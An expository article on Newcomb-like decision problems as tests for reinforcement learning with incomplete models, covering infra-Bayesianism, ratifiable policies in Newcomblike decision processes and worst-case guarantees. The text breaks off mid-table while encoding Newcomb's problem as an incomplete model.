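# Newcomb-like problems as tests of reinforcement learning with incomplete models

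## Why decision puzzles are used to test a theory of learning

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent does or would do. Philosophers have used such problems since 1969 to argue over what makes a choice rational. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed them in her research agenda as a test for any theory of reinforcement learning with incomplete models. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from experience how to collect reward, and a model is incomplete if it states some properties of the environment and leaves the rest open. Since 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed such a theory, infra-Bayesianism, and they discussed the puzzles in the series of posts that introduced it.

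### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced philosophers to the original puzzle. An agent may take either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in box B only if it forecast one-boxing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), 99% of the predictor's past forecasts were correct.

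| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two principles in Nozick's title conflict here. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made, so it dominates. But an agent who weighs the outcomes by the predictor's record expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from one-boxing, and only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from two-boxing. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it was. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, with 39.0% favoring two boxes and 31.2% favoring one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

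Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change whether box B is already full, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that box B is full. Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, ranks policies by what follows if the agent's decision procedure outputs them. The predictor used an accurate model of that procedure, so box B is full if the procedure outputs "one box", and an FDT agent also takes one box.

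EDT and FDT recommend different actions when a correlation does not come from a prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke because abstaining would not remove the lesion. The source of a correlation therefore matters. In the philosophical literature, the author of the puzzle tells the agent what that source is, but a learning agent has to find it out.

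### What a reinforcement learner has to know

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts at each step and its environment returns an observation with an associated reward. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of observations. The environment specifies the probability of each observation given the history and the agent's action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the agent's expected reward.

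*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bird that can step on three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability the bird doesn't know. Suppose the seeds are worth $1 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A bird that knew this would always use the best lever and earn an average of 60 cents a step. A hungry bird that settles too early on the middle lever averages 50 cents, and loses 10 cents a step for as long as it lives. This loss is called regret, and it is measured against the best policy for an agent that knew the environment from the start. If V(π, μ) is the expected reward of policy π in environment μ, and π* is the best policy for μ, the regret of π is V(π*, μ) − V(π, μ).

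Because rewards may go on forever, theorists usually discount them. A dollar that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t dollars, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a dollar a hundred steps away counts as about 37 cents. Learning takes time, and an agent that discounts heavily may never make up the reward it loses by trying the other levers. Theorists therefore usually ask whether regret, scaled so that total reward stays bounded, shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. If one family of policies achieves this in every environment on a list, the agent can learn which environment it is in, at least to the extent that knowing affects its reward.

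Most proofs of this sort rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted well. If the true environment starts with some probability, evidence can raise it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists what may go wrong if it starts with none: the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get the causal structure of the world wrong. Its predictions will still be nearly as good as those of its best hypothesis, which is useful for forecasting but does not guarantee that the agent acts well.

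### A predictor does not fit among the agent's hypotheses

With three levers, realizability is easy to satisfy, because the bird's hypotheses can cover every combination of three probabilities. The assumption fails once the environment contains something as complex as the agent. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation than the agent as a whole. Kosoy told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the agent is then too big for its own hypothesis space. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion from the fact that the agent is part of the world. An agent that modelled the world in every detail would have to model itself in every detail, and the self-model would be as big as the agent.

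The difficulty is greatest when the environment contains a predictor. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her later restatement of the programme, Kosoy gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each try to forecast the other by simulation. Alice's simulation of Bob has to include his simulation of her, which includes another simulation of Bob, so her computation never ends. Asking Bob for his forecast would not help, since Alice might hear it and do the opposite. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy therefore treats predictors as a special case of failed realizability: if something in the environment predicts the agent, the agent cannot predict it, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes that environment exactly.

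An agent can easily hold the hypothesis "Box B is full whenever I leave box A behind", which is short and involves no simulation of anybody, but it cannot hold a full account of how the predictor arrives at its forecasts. Kosoy called this limitation irreflexivity in 2018.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had tried another way to avoid the infinite regress. They gave every agent a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist, and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as though somebody had designed them together. An agent cannot assume that a predictor built by a stranger uses the same oracle.

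### Kosoy's argument in 2018

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian learner. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. A program ℓ bits long receives weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. Nobody could run AIXI because it is uncomputable, but it shows what perfect learning might look like. Kosoy discussed several flaws in this model.

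One problem for AIXI is that the world may contain traps, meaning mistakes that no later action can undo. If turning left at the first step leads to permanent bliss in one environment and to permanent misery in its mirror image, no agent can keep its regret low in both, and AIXI's hypotheses include both. Another problem is what she called Cartesian duality. AIXI reasons as if nothing outside it could alter its algorithm, but somebody can break into a robot's computer and rewrite the software. A third is irreflexivity, which arises because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so no guarantee covers a world with a second AIXI in it. Scaling the agent down does not help, since a smaller agent's hypotheses must be smaller still. Lastly, AIXI resembles an agent that follows CDT, so it will apparently fail on Newcomb-like problems.

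Kosoy thought this last complaint was less clear-cut than it looks. Philosophers who compare decision theories take the agent's model of the environment as given. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares give their FDT agent a finished set of probabilities and a graph that marks which events depend on its decision procedure. A learner has to acquire its model, and this can change the verdict. Kosoy argued that if AIXI faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it would learn to one-box, because it would come to expect money in the box whenever it one-boxed. One could still call it a causal reasoner, but the causal relations it had learned would not be those of physics.

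She did not think this resolved the other puzzles. To state them as learning problems, one needs an environment with a predictor that the agent cannot simulate, so one must deal with irreflexivity first. Her working hypothesis was that decision theory would be mostly solved, or would dissolve, given a solution to irreflexivity, value learning, and a way to allow for self-modification. She expected an AI system that learns human values to pick up some of its decision theory in the process. She thought self-modification could be addressed after irreflexivity and Cartesian duality.

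Her remedy for irreflexivity was the incomplete model. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is zero leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified, and those may be far too complex for the agent to compute. An agent with such a model can look for the policy with the highest guaranteed reward across all the environments the model allows, without guessing at the part it cannot describe.

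Kosoy named two tests for a theory that attempts to solve irreflexivity, and expected its later applications to supply more. The first is whether the theory leads to reasonable solutions when several agents interact. She already knew that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, incomplete models lead to Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. She did not yet know what happens in other games. The second test is to apply the theory to Newcomb-like puzzles, though she cautioned that "solving all of them might require additional elements, such as self-modification."

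The caveat is loose because Kosoy wrote "might", did not name the puzzles that would need something extra, and gave self-modification only as an example of what the extra element could be. On her terms, failure on one puzzle would not refute a theory of incomplete models, since the theory could be right about learning and still lack a part. But anyone who invokes the caveat should explain what the missing part is and how it would fix that particular failure.

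### What a failure tells the designer

Many environments are more complex than the agents in them, and nobody knows the best policy for most of these. Newcomb-like problems are unusual because their designer can work it out. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a designer outside the problem can treat the outcome as a function of the agent and try different agents to see which ends up richest, but the agent inside never observes that function.

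*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contains a small worked case. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 1 the predictor's forecasts match the agent's own frequencies, and at α = 0.5 they are coin flips. The agent's expected reward in dollars is

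(1 − p) + 10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)].

An agent that switches from always two-boxing to always one-boxing gives up $1 from the transparent box and gains an expected 10 × (2α − 1) dollars from the opaque one, where α is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when α is above 0.55, and two-boxing does when α is below it. An experimenter can vary α and check the learner's choice against a known answer.

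Philosophers pose these puzzles for a single occasion, but *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* recasts them as problems that a learner faces repeatedly. If, after thousands of rounds, the learner still earns less than the policy the designer computed, a shortage of data can't explain the shortfall, and if the problem contains no traps, neither can an early accident. The likely fault is then that none of the learner's hypotheses captures how the reward depends on the policy. The decision rule could also be at fault, since an agent may hold a good hypothesis and still choose the wrong action.

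Testing a theory of learning takes several puzzles, because a poor rule can get one right. Agents that follow evidential decision theory do well in Newcomb's problem, but Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that they fail at XOR blackmail, where agents that follow causal decision theory succeed. Both, she said, fail at counterfactual mugging. She wanted one rule that succeeds wherever something predicts the agent.

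### Are the predictors fair, and do they exist?

Defenders of CDT, including Allan Gibbard and William Harper and later David Lewis, have long argued that Newcomb-like problems are rigged to punish rational behaviour. If so, a two-boxer's poverty is no evidence against two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that anyone can write a rigged problem. For example, a predictor could give riches only to agents that always choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, but nobody should copy those agents.

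"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" argues that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent decides, not to how it reaches the decision. The paper informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but it admits that this definition cannot yet be made precise. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of one particular agent that uses functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent can never win. The informal definition is still mostly sufficient for a test of learning, because the designer is comparing policies and so needs the reward to depend on the policy, not on the type of algorithm that produced it.

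The puzzle needs a predictor with much less than 99% accuracy, which answers the further objection that no such predictor exists. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in play, and errors equally likely in both directions, one-boxing has the higher expected reward once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Weak predictors are common. Traders who expect a fund to sell at the end of each month lower their bids beforehand. Two copies of one program, each deciding whether to cooperate with the other, are in effect forecasts of each other. A blackmailer may threaten only those likely to pay. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 in damage, and wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000.

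These examples only partly answer the objection, because traders and blackmailers make mistakes, while some of the puzzles assume a predictor who never does. A theory that fails only when the predictor is perfect has a smaller problem than one that also fails when the predictor occasionally makes mistakes.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example about learning. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who wants someone too honest to steal even when nobody is watching. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or, if the applicant is a program, can read its source code. Learning agents commonly try actions at random to see what happens. An applicant who steals on a rare random impulse may well find that stealing is profitable, because the interviewer did not foresee that one theft or did not think it worth punishing. If the applicant then makes stealing its policy,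 the interviewer will see that and hire someone else.

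## Ordinary reinforcement learners in a repeated Newcomb's problem

Kosoy later extended her claim that AIXI would learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem to reinforcement learning algorithms in general, saying that they end up one-boxing because it gets them the money. The claim therefore does not depend on AIXI's vast set of hypotheses. Such an agent looks like it follows CDT, since its model has causal links from its actions to its observations and no causes behind the actions. Like AIXI, though, it learns those links from experience, so they need not match physical causation.

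What the agent learns from experience depends on whether the predictor foresees each action, including the agent's random experiments, or knows only how likely the agent is to take each action.

### When the predictor foresees the act

Suppose again that box A holds $1 and that box B holds $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing then pays $10 if the predictor expected it and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing pays $11 if the predictor expected one-boxing and $1 otherwise.

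A very simple learner keeps a numerical estimate of what each action pays. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took halfway towards the reward it received. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally tries the other one. Both estimates start at $0, and the learner happens to begin with two-boxing.

| Round | Action | Why | Reward | Estimate for one-boxing | Estimate for two-boxing |
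|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two boxes | Tie | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 2 | Two boxes | Higher estimate | $1 | $0 | $0.75 |
| 3 | One box | Experiment | $10 | $5.00 | $0.75 |
| 4 | One box | Higher estimate | $10 | $7.50 | $0.75 |
| 5 | Two boxes | Experiment | $1 | $7.50 | $0.88 |
| 6 | One box | Higher estimate | $10 | $8.75 | $0.88 |

The learner normally one-boxes at this stage, but in round 5 it tries two-boxing. The predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, so the learner gets $1. It never sees the $11 payoff that makes two-boxing look better than one-boxing, and its estimates approach $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing.

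The predictor need not be perfect. If it predicts the learner's choice correctly 90% of the time, one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing pays $2. In the long run, the learner's average payoff is higher for one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the same threshold the designer computed in the previous section.

Kosoy points out that predicting an agent's actions perfectly requires either an agent that doesn't randomize or a predictor with access to the agent's random bits. She also considers a predictor that bases its forecasts on the agent's past choices. In the simplest case, it fills box B if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1 now and brings in $10 a round later, so it is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than 10 cents now. An ordinary reinforcement learner that meets this condition and remembers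 its last action can learn to one-box, because the predictor reacts only to choices the agent has actually made.

### When the predictor knows only the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues think that another kind of predictor is more realistic for AI. A program can act at least pseudo-randomly, but someone with its source code can still work out the probability of each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows these probabilities but not which action the agent will take. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, box B is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes.

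One-boxing therefore pays 10p dollars on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 1. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $11 | $10.00 |
| 90% | $9 | $10 | $9.10 |
| 50% | $5 | $6 | $5.50 |
| 10% | $1 | $2 | $1.90 |
| 0% | $0 | $1 | $1.00 |

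Within any row, two-boxing pays $1 more, but the agent earns more by moving up the table. A learner that compares the two actions under its current policy measures only the difference within a row. Its experiments are misleading because two-boxing occasionally barely changes the policy that the predictor responds to.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem for the makers of self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer tests a car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so they treat the car the same way every day, and the manufacturer may well find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the extra travel time. But if it then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut these cars off. Journeys will take longer than in the experiment, and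 some of the safety benefit will disappear.

To study such cases in general, the paper defines a Newcomblike decision process, which extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities may also depend on the policy, meaning the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. The process has a transition function T(s, a, π), a bounded reward function R(s, a, s′, π) and a discount factor γ, where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so they specify what an agent that always one-boxes would receive if it two-boxed.

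Most of the results assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the probabilities. An environment that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour satisfies this assumption. The environment doesn't have to respond rationally, which distinguishes the model from a game. For instance, human drivers may respond to a crude idea of how the car behaves.

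### Value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies

The learners in the paper are value-based, meaning that they estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state and use these estimates to choose actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, in proportion to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimate and β is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the actions, and as the temperature falls it increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate.

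A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, only "always two-box" is ratifiable, since two-boxing pays $1 more under every policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the learner becomes greedy, so that its probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

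A greedy learner that still tries two-boxing occasionally cannot converge to always one-boxing, which is the best policy for this problem. If it did, those trials would pay $11 on average, compared with $10 for one-boxing. Its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would switch to two-boxing.

A softmax learner shows how this loses money. Suppose its temperature β falls slowly enough that its estimates keep up with its policy. The estimate for two-boxing is then always $1 higher, and the learner one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/β)). As β falls, it chooses the action with the higher estimate more often and earns less. At β = 1 it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns $3.42 a round. At β = 0.5 it one-boxes 12% of the time and earns $2.07. At β = 0.2 it almost always two-boxes and earns $1.06.

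The theorem doesn't cover learners that never settle. One example is an ε-greedy learner that estimates each action's value by its average reward so far, and whose experiments become so rare that the predictor practically always forecasts the action the learner currently favours. If it starts out favouring two-boxing, it gets $1 a round, its rare attempts at one-boxing pay nothing, and it never changes. If it starts out favouring one-boxing, it gets $10 a round until an experiment with two-boxing pays $11. It then switches to two-boxing, but the predictor now forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The next round pays only $1, which lowers the average for two-boxing to $6, and the learner switches back. It takes nine more experiments at $11 each before two-boxing looks better again, and then only for one round. A learner that starts out favouring one-boxing therefore keeps switching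 forever, but it one-boxes almost all the time and earns nearly $10 a round.

Both outcomes are consistent with another theorem in the paper, on how often such a learner takes each action. If these frequencies settle, then for any two actions the learner keeps taking a positive share of the time, always taking one must pay the same as always taking the other. Always one-boxing pays $10 and always two-boxing pays $1, so the learner must end up doing one or the other nearly all the time. Bell and colleagues rule out a learner that keeps exploring and converges to one-boxing, but it is too strong to say that an ordinary learner two-boxes if the predictor sees only its policy.

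Continued exploration also matters, because a learner that stops experimenting may never find out that two-boxing pays $1 more. For such learners, the paper proves only that the actions they still take must be equally good under the final policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including "always one-box". A learner that stops exploring early can therefore keep the better policy, but only by luck, since it can just as easily keep a bad one.

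Even this weaker condition excludes the best policy in some problems. In one example from the paper, the first of two actions always pays $1 more than the second, but the environment deducts 100 × (p − 0.5)² dollars, where p is the agent's probability of taking the first action. The best policy is p = 0.505, because above that the deduction grows faster than the gain from taking the first action more often. A learner that starts with this policy will abandon it, because it sees the first action pay $1 more than the second.

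### Which algorithms the theorem covers

Bell and colleagues show that their conditions on the estimates hold for Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA in every continuous Newcomblike decision process, provided the learner stores its estimates in a table, explores forever and uses suitable learning rates. To value the next state, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value there, SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, and Expected SARSA averages over all actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The theorem extends to learners that use a neural network instead of a table if the network's estimates converge to the true values for the policy.

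The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, or model-based learners, which predict what the environment will do and then plan. The paper leaves both for later work. AIXI is model-based, so the theorem neither confirms nor refutes Kosoy's original claim about it.

Other learners avoid the problem by attaching values to whole policies instead of single actions. An agent that one-boxes for a hundred rounds and then two-boxes for a hundred collects about $1,000 and then about $100, so it can easily compare the two policies. The paper cites earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. But an agent with two actions and 20 states has over a million policies even if it never randomizes, and testing each one separately makes no use of what the agent could have learned about how the world works. Kosoy therefore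 thinks blind trial and error over policies misses the point.

### Death in Damascus

A ratifiable policy can be a good one. In Death in Damascus, which the paper takes from Gibbard and Harper, Death will come for the agent tomorrow, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the agent will be. In this version he knows only the agent's policy. If he knew the act itself, the agent could not escape. Suppose survival is worth $10. An agent that stays with probability p finds Death in Damascus with probability p, so staying pays 10 × (1 − p) dollars on average and fleeing pays 10p. The policy therefore earns 20p(1 − p) on average. This is zero if the agent's choice is certain, and it peaks at $5 when p = 0.5, where staying and fleeing pay the same and the policy is ratifiable.

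Tossing a fair coin is also the only ratifiable policy. Fleeing is better than staying when p is above 0.5, worse when p is below 0.5, and equally good when p = 0.5. Here the theorem permits the learner to converge to the best policy.

An ε-greedy learner still can't do it, because it always favours one city. If it stays in Damascus 90% of the time, staying pays $1 on average and going to Aleppo pays $9. Once its estimates reflect this, it switches to favouring Aleppo. Death follows, and Damascus begins to look safer. Whichever city it favours, it earns 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = $1.80 a day. If it cuts its exploration to 1%, it earns about 20 cents. Over a long period it may spend half its days in each city, like an agent that tosses a coin, but it still earns less because Death responds to each day's policy and not to the long-run record.

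A softmax learner can approach the even mixture because it adjusts its probabilities gradually. Bell and colleagues tested this on a lopsided version in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets $5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature as n^−α, where n is the number of rounds and α sets the speed of cooling, and simulated at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each α. The learner reliably found the mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough. With faster cooling it often failed, and the success rate had a visible kink at α = 0.5.

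Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. The proof matches each policy with all the policies that use only the actions that are best under it, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is matched with itself. Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. For example, if Death always went to Damascus when p was at least one half and to Aleppo otherwise, the agent would always have a reason to favour the other city, so no policy would be ratifiable.

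But a learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Near that policy, the environment gives a higher reward for whichever action the agent takes slightly more often, so the agent learns to take that action even more often and moves further away. They prove that a softmax learner with a falling temperature almost surely never converges in this problem if it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for every action.

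They suspect the same of a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, which gains $1 for a win and loses $10 for a defeat. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner cycled between the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last, so even its long-run frequencies did not seem to settle. They support this with experiments and diagrams but have no proof.

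### Environments that react to hypothetical histories

A Newcomblike decision process may depend on what the agent would do in any of its states, including states it isn't in. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) introduces "extended environments", which receive the agent itself as an input, along with the history so far. Such an environment can simulate the agent on any other history and let the reward depend on the result. According to the paper, this generalizes Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike decision processes, which involve only histories that differ from the real one in the latest observation. One of the paper's environments rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero.

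One environment in the paper is simple enough for both frameworks. A quarter of the rooms the agent enters contain a button, and the agent gains $1 for pushing it and loses $1 for not pushing it. If a room has no button, the environment computes whether the agent would have pushed one, then takes $1 if so and pays $1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −$0.50 a room, and an agent that never pushes averages +$0.50. But in a room with a button, pushing is always $2 better than not pushing, so every ratifiable policy pushes it.

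Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners in this environment for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. A Q-learner averaged −$0.45 a room, and DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network, averaged −$0.47. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods, which the theorem on ratifiable policies does not cover. A2C averaged −$0.50, the same as an agent that always pushes. PPO did best with −$0.24, which is what an agent would earn by pushing about three buttons in four. Learners outside the theorem's scope can therefore do badly here too, though these results don't prove anything about policy-gradient methods in general. In the rooms without buttons, the reward does not depend on what the agent does there, and none of these learners examines what it would do elsewhere.

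Rewards in extended environments can also depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. The paper gives an example with two agents that always take action *a* in practice. Before the first move, the environment simulates what each agent would do if it had just taken action *b*, and pays $1 if the agent would take *a*. One agent would, so it gets the dollar, while the other would take *b* and gets nothing. Neither ever takes *b*, so they behave identically in every situation they can reach but earn different amounts. A learner that judges its actions by their rewards cannot discover why the amounts differ.

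### Kosoy's later position

Kosoy has since written that a classical reinforcement learner succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem but fails to converge to the optimal reward in an arbitrary repeated Newcomb-like game. The claim about the original problem holds most clearly when the predictor foresees the agent's actions. Kosoy has acknowledged that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to deal with, because the agent can't easily discover such a dependence from experience. She thinks an incomplete model could express this dependence, but the model would be fairly complex and difficult to learn.

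Her examples of failure are repeated versions of XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. She argues that a classical learner fails in both because its hypotheses all assume that the environment responds only to what has already happened. No such hypothesis describes a predictor that responds to what the agent would do.

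## How an incomplete model represents a predictor

An incomplete model is a set of environments. It can represent a predictor by including one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made. The agent then needs a rule for acting without knowing which environment is real. The rule is easiest to explain with slot machines, where there is no predictor.

### Acting on a set of environments

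*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the example of a casino with two slot machines that pay $1 or nothing. The left machine wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right machine with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The casino may reset both probabilities before every play, and the agent doesn't have any information about how it chooses them. A Bayesian agent has to pick a prior, and the ranges don't determine which one. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it plays the left machine. If its prior is uniform over both ranges, it plays the right machine, because the average probability of winning under that prior is 0.6 for the right machine and 0.5 for the left.

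An agent with an incomplete model doesn't need a prior over the ranges. The left machine pays at least 30 cents a play on average and the right machine pays at least 40 cents, so the agent plays the right machine.

In general, an incomplete model Φ is a non-empty convex set of environments. "Convex" means that if Φ contains two environments, it also contains every mixture of them, such as the environment in which a hidden coin toss at the start decides which of the two the agent will face. An agent that thinks either is possible, and has no view on which is likelier, has no reason to exclude the coin toss. If V(π, μ) is again the expected reward of policy π in environment μ, the worst-case value of π is

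V_Φ(π) = min V(π, μ), over all environments μ in Φ,

and the rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. Adding the mixtures to the set never changes this value, because the reward in a mixture is an average of the rewards in its parts and can't be lower than all of them.

If the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4 forever, an agent following this rule earns 30 cents a play less than one that knows this. It would stay at the right machine even after watching the left one win all evening, because the model allows the casino to cut the left machine's odds as soon as the agent sits down there. An agent that suspects the odds are fixed needs another hypothesis in which they are.

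The same choice can be described as a game. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats each machine as having an unknown set of possible outcome distributions, and shows that this is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which, every round, the agent picks a machine and an adversary picks a distribution from that machine's set. In informal discussions the adversary is called Murphy, after Murphy's law. Murphy is only a way of computing a guarantee, and the agent doesn't have to believe that a real adversary exists.

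The agent's guarantee does depend on what Murphy can see. Suppose the casino also promises that the two probabilities add up to 1.1. An agent that tosses a fair coin to pick a machine then averages 55 cents whatever the casino does, more than either machine guarantees alone. But if the casino sees the coin before it sets the odds, it can give the chosen machine its lowest probability every time, and the guarantee drops to 35 cents. It also matters whether a predictor can see the agent's coin.

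### What it means to learn an incomplete model

An agent usually has many incomplete models and doesn't know which of them are true. Kosoy's 2018 definition of learning asks how much the agent loses by this ignorance. A class H of incomplete models is learnable if there is a family of policies π*_γ, one for each discount factor γ, such that for every model Φ in H

max_π min_{μ∈Φ} V_γ(π, μ) − min_{μ∈Φ} V_γ(π*_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

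Here V_γ is the expected discounted reward, scaled so that it stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The left term is the best guarantee that any policy π can achieve if Φ is known to be true from the start. The other term is what the learner's policy guarantees if Φ is true but the learner doesn't know this in advance. The difference between them is the worst-case regret, which must go to zero as γ approaches 1.

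Classical regret compares the learner with the best policy for the true environment, while worst-case regret compares it with the best policy for someone who knew only the true model. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) applies the worst-case comparison to a fixed number of rounds T. It defines regret as T times the best guaranteed reward per round under the true model, minus the learner's expected total reward.

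Suppose the agent in the casino has a second model, in which the left machine wins with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and the right machine could do anything. This model's best guarantee is 60 cents, from the left machine, so a sensible learner starts there. As long as it averages 60 cents or more, it has no regret under either model. If its average falls further below 60 cents than bad luck can explain, the second model is false, and the learner moves to the right machine for its guaranteed 40 cents.

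The learner may never find out which model is true, because the left machine could win 65% of the time forever under either model. Kosoy and Pathak observe that their own learner likewise can't detect possibilities that the adversary never uses, and doesn't need to detect them.

With a longer list of models, the agent can give each one a weight, as a Bayesian gives weights to environments, and choose the policy with the highest weighted average of worst-case values. If the list is countable, every weight is positive, and the class is learnable at all, this policy learns it. Because the class is learnable, some policy drives the regret under every model to zero. That policy also drives the weighted average of the regrets to zero, and the chosen policy's weighted average is at least as low. The regret under a model with a weight of one tenth, for example, is at most ten times the average, so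 it goes to zero too.

If the environment has one of the properties on the agent's list, the agent will eventually earn at least as much as that property guarantees, even if it can never describe the rest of the environment.

### Encoding the predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is one of the things the agent can't describe, but it can describe what happens after each possible forecast. To turn the problem into an incomplete model:

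1. List the policies the predictor might expect. In Newcomb's problem these are "one-box" and "two-box".
2. For each of them, write down the environment the agent would face after that forecast. If the predictor expected one-boxing, box B contains $1,000,000. If it expected two-boxing, box B is empty.
3. Put all these environments into one incomplete model, with no probabilities among them. The agent therefore never has to simulate the predictor.
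4. In each environment, add a contradiction outcome. If the agent does something other than what the forecast policy prescribes, it receives the best possible value.

Without the last step, the worst-case rule would give the wrong answer:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, ordinary payoffs | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
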